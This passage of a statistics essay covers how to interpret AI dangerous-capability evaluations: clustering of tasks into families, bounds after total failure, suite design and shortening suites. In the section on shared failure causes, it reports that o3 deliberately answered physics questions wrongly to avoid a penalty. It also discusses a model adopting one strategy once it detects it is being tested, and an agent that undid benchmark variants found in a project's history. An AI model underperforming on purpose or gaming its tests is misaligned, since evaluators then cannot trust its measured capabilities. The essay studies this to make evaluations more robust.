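Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures by AI developers. None gave the dependence structure needed to interpret its results, and only one result included an exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harmful output.

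Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. It does note that for one of the four prompts, the problem appeared in about half of the samples, which Kaur calls "intra-cluster correlation described in words". Readers can calculate an interval for the rate per prompt (0.33% to 3.09%), but not for the rate per response, which is what users experience.

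### Borrowing ρ from other models

The most obvious way to estimate ρ is from a stronger model's results on the same suite. In the worked example where a model solved half of the 40 tasks, the estimate of ρ was 0.49, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.83. Across that interval, the beta-binomial bound for the model that failed every task ranges from 10.0% to 24.5%. This range assumes that ρ is the same for both models.

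A value of ρ estimated from a strong model may well not hold for a weak one. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, studies how often two members of a group fall on the same side of a cutoff. In one example, their underlying scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6. The correlation between whether each member exceeds the cutoff is then 0.32 if a tenth of the population lies above it, and 0.18 if only a hundredth does. If passing a task means exceeding a high cutoff in ability, the strong model's ρ would be too high for the weak one.

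The shared-step model can lead to the opposite conclusion. In an earlier example, a strong model found the flaw in 90% of families and then got the exploit to work half the time, so its ρ was only 0.09. Using that ρ for a weaker model that failed every task gives an upper bound of 8.5% on its average success rate. But suppose the weaker model finds the flaw much less often and, when it does, also gets the exploit to work half the time. Total failure then rules out only average rates above 16%, nearly twice the first bound. Noonan likewise shows that whether the correlation fades for rare events depends on the shape of the joint distribution.

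Estimating ρ from families that strong models mostly solve, such as those of Honarvar and colleagues, is therefore risky. Models with low but nonzero success rates are a better choice, although they provide few successes for estimating ρ.

Crop scientists faced the same difficulty with samples that contained no disease. Madden (1996), in *Plant-Disease Incidence*, derived confidence intervals for this case from the size of the groups, the number of groups and an assumed ρ. Madden and Hughes (1999) used earlier data either to choose a fixed ρ or to predict it from the rate of disease. A tester with results from many models could similarly plot ρ against success rate, but would have to extrapolate the curve for a model that failed every task.

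A tester can assign probabilities to many values of ρ instead of choosing one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* does this with a beta-binomial model and broad starting assumptions about both the average success rate and the amount of clustering. Under those assumptions, ρ has an even chance of being above 0.59. For the invented suite, the model gives a 95% probability that the average success rate is below about 20%. In simulations, this was the only method tested whose intervals had the right coverage for clustered questions at every sample size. But the simulated data came from the same starting assumptions, so the result can't justify those assumptions for a real suite.

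The 31% figure avoids the problem because it allows for any ρ up to 1. When a decision depends on whether the true bound is 10% or 25%, a borrowed ρ is not reliable enough, and the tester should use 31%.

### A step shared by every family

Even the 31% figure assumes that the eight families are independent. They may not be if every task requires the same tool or skill, or if the test set-up has a fault. In the extreme case, one cause decides all 40 results, so the suite counts as a single task, and a single failure rules out only success rates above 95%.

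A fault of this kind forced Honarvar and colleagues to discard all results from one configuration of DeepSeek V3.2, which had a bug in how it called tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that runs failing because of the same limit, such as too little memory, are not independent, and that files left over from one run can affect the next.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects many examples from published evaluations. In some, tool-use errors accounted for over half of the failed tasks. In others, a model refused to attempt tasks and its refusals counted as failures.

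A model might also fail on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because doing too well would be penalized. Kaur considers a model that works out it is being tested and adopts one strategy for the whole evaluation. All the results then depend on that choice, so together they can't reveal more about the model than the choice itself does, however many tasks the suite has.

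Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study how much doubts about independence should lower confidence in a safety system, such as one in a nuclear power plant, that passes every test. A software failure in their study corresponds here to a success by the model. If a software failure has probability x on each test, the chance of seeing none in n tests is (1 − x)^n under independence but 1 − x under total dependence, however large n is. Salako and Zhao ask an assessor to state the probability that successive tests are positively correlated, then calculate the lowest confidence compatible with that answer. Their analysis suggests that assuming independence can be extremely optimistic.

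Even a small chance of a hidden fault greatly weakens the evidence from total failure. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving each task has about a 1 in 7,500 chance of failing 40 independent tasks. A model without the capability is certain to fail them all, so total failure is about 7,500 times as likely for that model. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that a hidden fault makes every run fail, whichever model is being tested. The capable model's chance of total failure rises to just over 10%, and the ratio falls to about 10. Halving the chance of a hidden fault would raise the ratio to about 20, while doubling the number of tasks would barely change it.

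### When the tester finds the common cause

If a model fails every task and the failures turn out to have a common cause, the result is still useful, but it is evidence about something different. Before interpreting the result, the tester has to determine whether the cause lies in the set-up or in the model.

Anthropic advises that a task is usually broken if an advanced model fails it in every one of many runs. This rule of thumb suits tasks that developers expect their models to do. In a suite for dangerous capabilities, a score of zero may well be correct, so the tester needs other evidence. A reference model known to have the capability can provide it, and Kaur's template asks for one. If the reference model passes under the same conditions, a fault that blocks every model is unlikely. The tested model could still have a problem of its own, such as refusals, which the tester may be able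 to find in the logs of its runs.

If a fault in the set-up caused the failures, they are not evidence about the model's ability, and the tester should fix the fault and run the suite again.

If the logs show instead that the model reached the same step in all 40 tasks and failed there each time, the tester has 40 attempts at that step. The model can't complete a task more often than it completes a step the task requires. So evidence that it can't do the step is also evidence that it can't do any other task that needs the step under similar conditions, including tasks unlike those in the suite. For assessing a real attack that depends on the step, this may be more useful than 40 failures with 40 unrelated causes. But the failures provide almost no reassurance about an attack that avoids the step or in which a human accomplice does it.

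If the failures share a cause, the score could also rise suddenly. Suppose every task in the invented suite requires the same debugging tool, and the model can't use it but would complete half of the tasks if it learned to. It scores 0 out of 40 now, but if an update teaches it to use the tool, its expected score rises to 20. If each of the eight families instead required a different step that the model couldn't do, learning one of those steps would raise the expected score only to 2.5.

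Changes to the test itself can have a similar effect. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce scientific results. According to Anthropic, the score rose to 95% after a researcher found overly strict grading, ambiguous instructions and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and after the model ran in a less restrictive scaffold.

Some shared limits have a more gradual effect. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that cybersecurity agents improve steadily each time their token limit is multiplied by a constant factor. If a token limit caused all 40 failures, raising it might add successes a few at a time. For a missing tool or skill, the tester can measure the possible jump in successes before any update by supplying the missing step and running the rest of each task.

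## How should families be handled when a suite is built or shortened?

Suite builders often have to choose between writing a new template and making another variant of an existing one. Survey designers face a similar choice, because reaching another village costs much more than interviewing one more person in a village they have already reached. *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys* (Aliaga and Ren, 2006) gives a formula for the best number of interviews per village, which can also be used to choose the number of variants per template.

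Let c_F be the cost of setting up a family before it contains any tasks, and c_V the cost of each variant, including the first. A budget B then pays for B / (c_F + m·c_V) families of m tasks. With that number of families, the variance of the average score is

(v / B) × (c_F + m·c_V) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m.

Once the brackets are multiplied out, only two terms depend on m. One is c_F(1 − ρ)/m, which falls as families get larger, and the other is c_V·ρ·m, which rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

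best m = √((c_F / c_V) × (1 − ρ) / ρ).

| ρ | c_F/c_V = 2 | c_F/c_V = 10 | c_F/c_V = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 21.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 10.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

If setting up a family costs ten times as much as adding a variant, the best number of variants per family is about three at ρ = 0.5 and only one at ρ = 0.9. Household surveys can use much larger groups because neighbours are less alike than variants of a task. Aliaga and Ren found an average ρ of 0.06 across 48 surveys, which makes about 18 interviews per area the best number when adding an area costs 20 times as much as adding an interview.

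A suite loses little efficiency if its number of variants per family is slightly off the best one. At a ratio of 10 and ρ = 0.5, the invented suite of 8 families of 5 costs 120 units, counting a variant as one unit, and is worth 13.3 independent tasks. Nine families of three cost 117 units and are worth 13.5. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* gives a similar example from medicine, where each patient costs 60 and each measurement 10. The study costs 12,180 in total with one measurement per patient, 8,640 with three, 8,400 with four and 9,660 with eight.

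This tolerance is useful because authors rarely know ρ. The earlier estimate from eight families had an interval from 0.19 to 0.83, and the best number of variants falls from about six at the low end to one or two at the high end. Making three variants per family would give an error bar at most about 7% wider than the best possible for any ρ in that interval.

The cost of a variant should include running it. A program may write variants for almost nothing, but every model tested has to attempt each one. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $3.26 per task on SWE-bench Verified, and up to $32 for the most expensive agent. If a suite is meant for a hundred models, each variant's runs must be paid for a hundred times but the template only once, which favours smaller families.

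Adding new tasks is usually better than repeating runs on existing ones. Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed total number of runs, spreading them over as many tasks as possible minimises the variance. More runs per task help only when there are no tasks left to add, and variants can still be useful then. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), running each question once stopped reducing the error when the questions ran out, while averaging over several wordings of each question eventually halved the error that remained. But rewording existing questions cannot measure how a model would do on kinds of question that are missing from the suite.

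The formula minimises the variance of an average, so a tester who expects a model to fail every task may need a different number of tasks per family. At a cost ratio of 10 and ρ = 0.5, the family size that gives the largest effective number for total failure per unit of cost is six under the beta-binomial model and three under the shared-step model. If the tester wants a bound that holds for any ρ, only the number of families matters, so one task per family is best. The 120 units would then cover ten families, and the bound would fall from 31% to 26%.

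### Options for an existing suite

A tester who inherits a suite can keep one task per family, average the results within each family, weight the tasks, or fit a statistical model of the families. The choice matters in the uneven version of the invented suite, which has one family of 19 tasks and seven of 3. At ρ = 0.5, the plain average of its 40 tasks is only as precise as an average of 6.9 independent tasks.

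Keeping one task per family raises the effective number of tasks to 8, cuts the number to run from 40 to 8, and requires no estimate of ρ. However, it discards much useful information when siblings differ a lot. At ρ = 0.1, the eight tasks still count as 8 independent tasks, while the full suite, averaged within families, would count as 22. The tester also has to decide which sibling to keep. A random choice suits an average score, but the easiest sibling is better for an inability claim, because a model that fails it will probably fail the harder ones too. In the PW Crack series, the easiest is the script with a readable password.

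Averaging within families and then across them uses every result and gives the precision of 12.3 independent tasks at ρ = 0.5. The tester can calculate the error bar from the spread of the eight family averages, again without knowing ρ. However, the score now describes a random family instead of a random task, and one odd task in a small family can move it noticeably. The spread is also estimated roughly, from only eight averages, so a 95% interval has to extend 2.4 standard errors each way instead of the usual 2.

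Weights such as METR's give a slightly smaller effective number of independent tasks here, 11.3, but they lose less than family averages do if ρ turns out to be low. They also make the score harder to interpret.

A statistical model can estimate ρ and use it to choose the weights, but even the best possible weights give only 12.4 effective independent tasks, barely more than simple averaging. Its main advantage is that it can also predict results on new families, though this requires data from many families and preferably many AI models. If an AI model has failed every task, averaging and weighting don't help, and a statistical model's estimate still depends heavily on its assumptions.

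### What siblings are good for

Siblings can reveal that a model has memorised an answer. If an author changes the password and flag in a password-checker challenge and the model still submits the original flag, it must have seen the original challenge or a write-up of it. A variant that leaves the answer unchanged is a weaker test, because a model that remembers the solution may be able to adapt it.

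Variants also let evaluators separate the effect of a change from luck. An agent that fixes a bug once and then fails on a rewritten version might have failed a second attempt at the original too. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) therefore ran each agent 20 times on the original version of a bug and once on each of 20 variants. The variants rewrote the surrounding code without changing its behaviour, for example by swapping the branches of a condition, renaming variables or inserting code that never runs. The experiment covered 54 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, with four models in two scaffolds, totalling 17,280 runs.

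Success fell by up to 6.7 percentage points on the variants, and the change was statistically significant in 6 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and suite. About two-thirds of the largest drop came from three of the 26 bugs, each of which fell by nearly 40 points. The evidence for most individual bugs was weak, since only 14 of 432 comparisons had a 95% interval that excluded zero, no more than chance could produce. A drop also doesn't establish memorisation, because some of the inserted code contained decoys that misled agents searching for terms from the bug report. One agent noticed the rewriting in the project's history and undid it, restoring the original.

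Mahmud and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of runs on rewritten code, using a fresh variant for each run gives the most precise estimate of average success across variants. A tester who wants to know which variants are hard would still have to run each one more than once.

A third use is to measure reliability on one kind of problem. If a model passes 299 independently generated password checkers in a row, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that it solves at least 99% of such checkers. This is the zero-success bound with passes and failures exchanged. Tasks from other families can't replace these siblings for someone who plans to use the model for exactly that job.

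Measuring a model's reliability across many kinds of work requires different kinds of task. In a January 2026 note, METR estimated that measuring the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, more than the 228 in its whole suite. If the tasks were too similar, the suite might not include the kind that the model fails in actual use.

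Three hundred tasks in 60 families of five would fall short of this. Under the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.5, they are equivalent to about 137 independent tasks, so a perfect score would support a claim of about 98% reliability. METR notes that the share of broken or wrongly scored tasks must also be far below 1%, because otherwise even a perfect model might never reach 99%.

### Shortening a suite by its outcome patterns

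Testers often want a shorter suite because agents are expensive to run. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on benchmark compression, which estimates the result of a whole evaluation by running part of it. The review cites evidence that less than 20% of the questions in some widely used benchmarks can give nearly the same results as the full set. Many of the methods reviewed use earlier models' results to choose which tasks to run.

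*BenchScope* describes a simple method of this kind. It starts with no tasks and repeatedly adds the one that raises the participation ratio most. In the earlier four-task matrix, suppose it adds task 1 first. Adding task 2, which correlates with task 1 at 0.5, would give a ratio of 1.6, while adding task 3 or 4 would give 2. The method therefore takes one task from each pair of siblings, even though its input does not label the pairs.

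On BigCodeBench, Sha and Zhao report that 50 tasks chosen this way had a participation ratio of 37.8, compared with 4.2 for 50 random tasks. The 4.2 is hard to reconcile with the roughly 19 they found for 100 tasks spread over seven libraries. By the participation ratio formula, 50 random tasks should also give about 19, so the real gain is probably twofold instead of ninefold. The 37.8 is almost exactly what 50 unrelated tasks would give with 153 models, but some of the chosen tasks may look unrelated only by chance.

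The advantage was smaller when Sha and Zhao chose tasks using the weaker 60% of models and then ranked the stronger 40%. With 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the short form ordered about 90% of model pairs the same way as the full suite, compared with about 88% for a random selection. They recommend the method only if the full suite's ratio is above 3 and the short form keeps at least a tenth of the tasks. Otherwise, random selection is good enough.

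Ndzomga's even simpler rule keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because a task gives the most information about ability when the chance of success is near one half. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks while largely preserving the ranking of agents. Scores were harder to predict than rankings. The best short forms in the study explained 90% of the variance in full scores in one test, but only 65% when the agents used an unfamiliar scaffold.

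Ling and colleagues conclude that no compression ratio is safe for every benchmark, and that a short form can be relied on only for the properties its developers have checked. A short form can preserve the overall ranking of models and still distort the gaps between their scores or reverse the order of two models that score closely. Ling and colleagues also distinguish compression from repair, which removes faulty or guessable questions. A repaired suite may be better, but it measures something different and needs its own validation.

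### Compressible does not mean redundant

A ranking depends on tasks that some models pass and others fail, but an inability claim often depends on tasks that no model has passed so far, and the selection methods discard these unsolved tasks. Adding a task that every model fails never raises the participation ratio. Even if it were unrelated to every task already chosen, a task that 2% of models solve would raise the ratio by only about 0.15, compared with 1 for a task that half of them solve. Ndzomga's filter excludes both unsolved tasks and those that only 2% of models solve. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) turns the filter into an ordering, with tasks closest to a 50% solve rate first, so a task that no earlier agent solved comes last.

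Suppose no model has solved any task in one of the invented suite's eight families, and then a new model solves one. Its score on the full suite rises by 2.5 percentage points, which may not change its rank. But for a tester worried about a dangerous capability, that success could be the most important result in the evaluation. A short form of ten randomly chosen tasks would omit that task 75% of the time and the whole family 22% of the time.

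This problem remains even when predictions of average performance are accurate. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* used results on only 16 questions to predict models' scores on 112 other sets of questions, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. An error of that size could hide the difference between a model that never succeeds and one that succeeds 5% of the time.

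Predictions from old results are also least reliable for new models. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) tested methods that use older models' results to choose a few benchmarks, then use those benchmarks to predict newer models' scores. In one test, after a correction for the newer models' generally higher scores, no method did better than predicting the same average for every newer model.

Ndzomga recommends reserving full runs for occasions such as major capability transitions. But the first sign of a transition in a dangerous capability may be a success on a task that the short form leaves out.

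A safer way to shorten such a suite is to remove siblings only after comparing their solutions, and to keep at least the easiest task in every family, even those that no model has solved. If a model passes one of these tasks, the tester can run the rest of that family to find out whether the success was luck, a memorised answer or a reliable skill.
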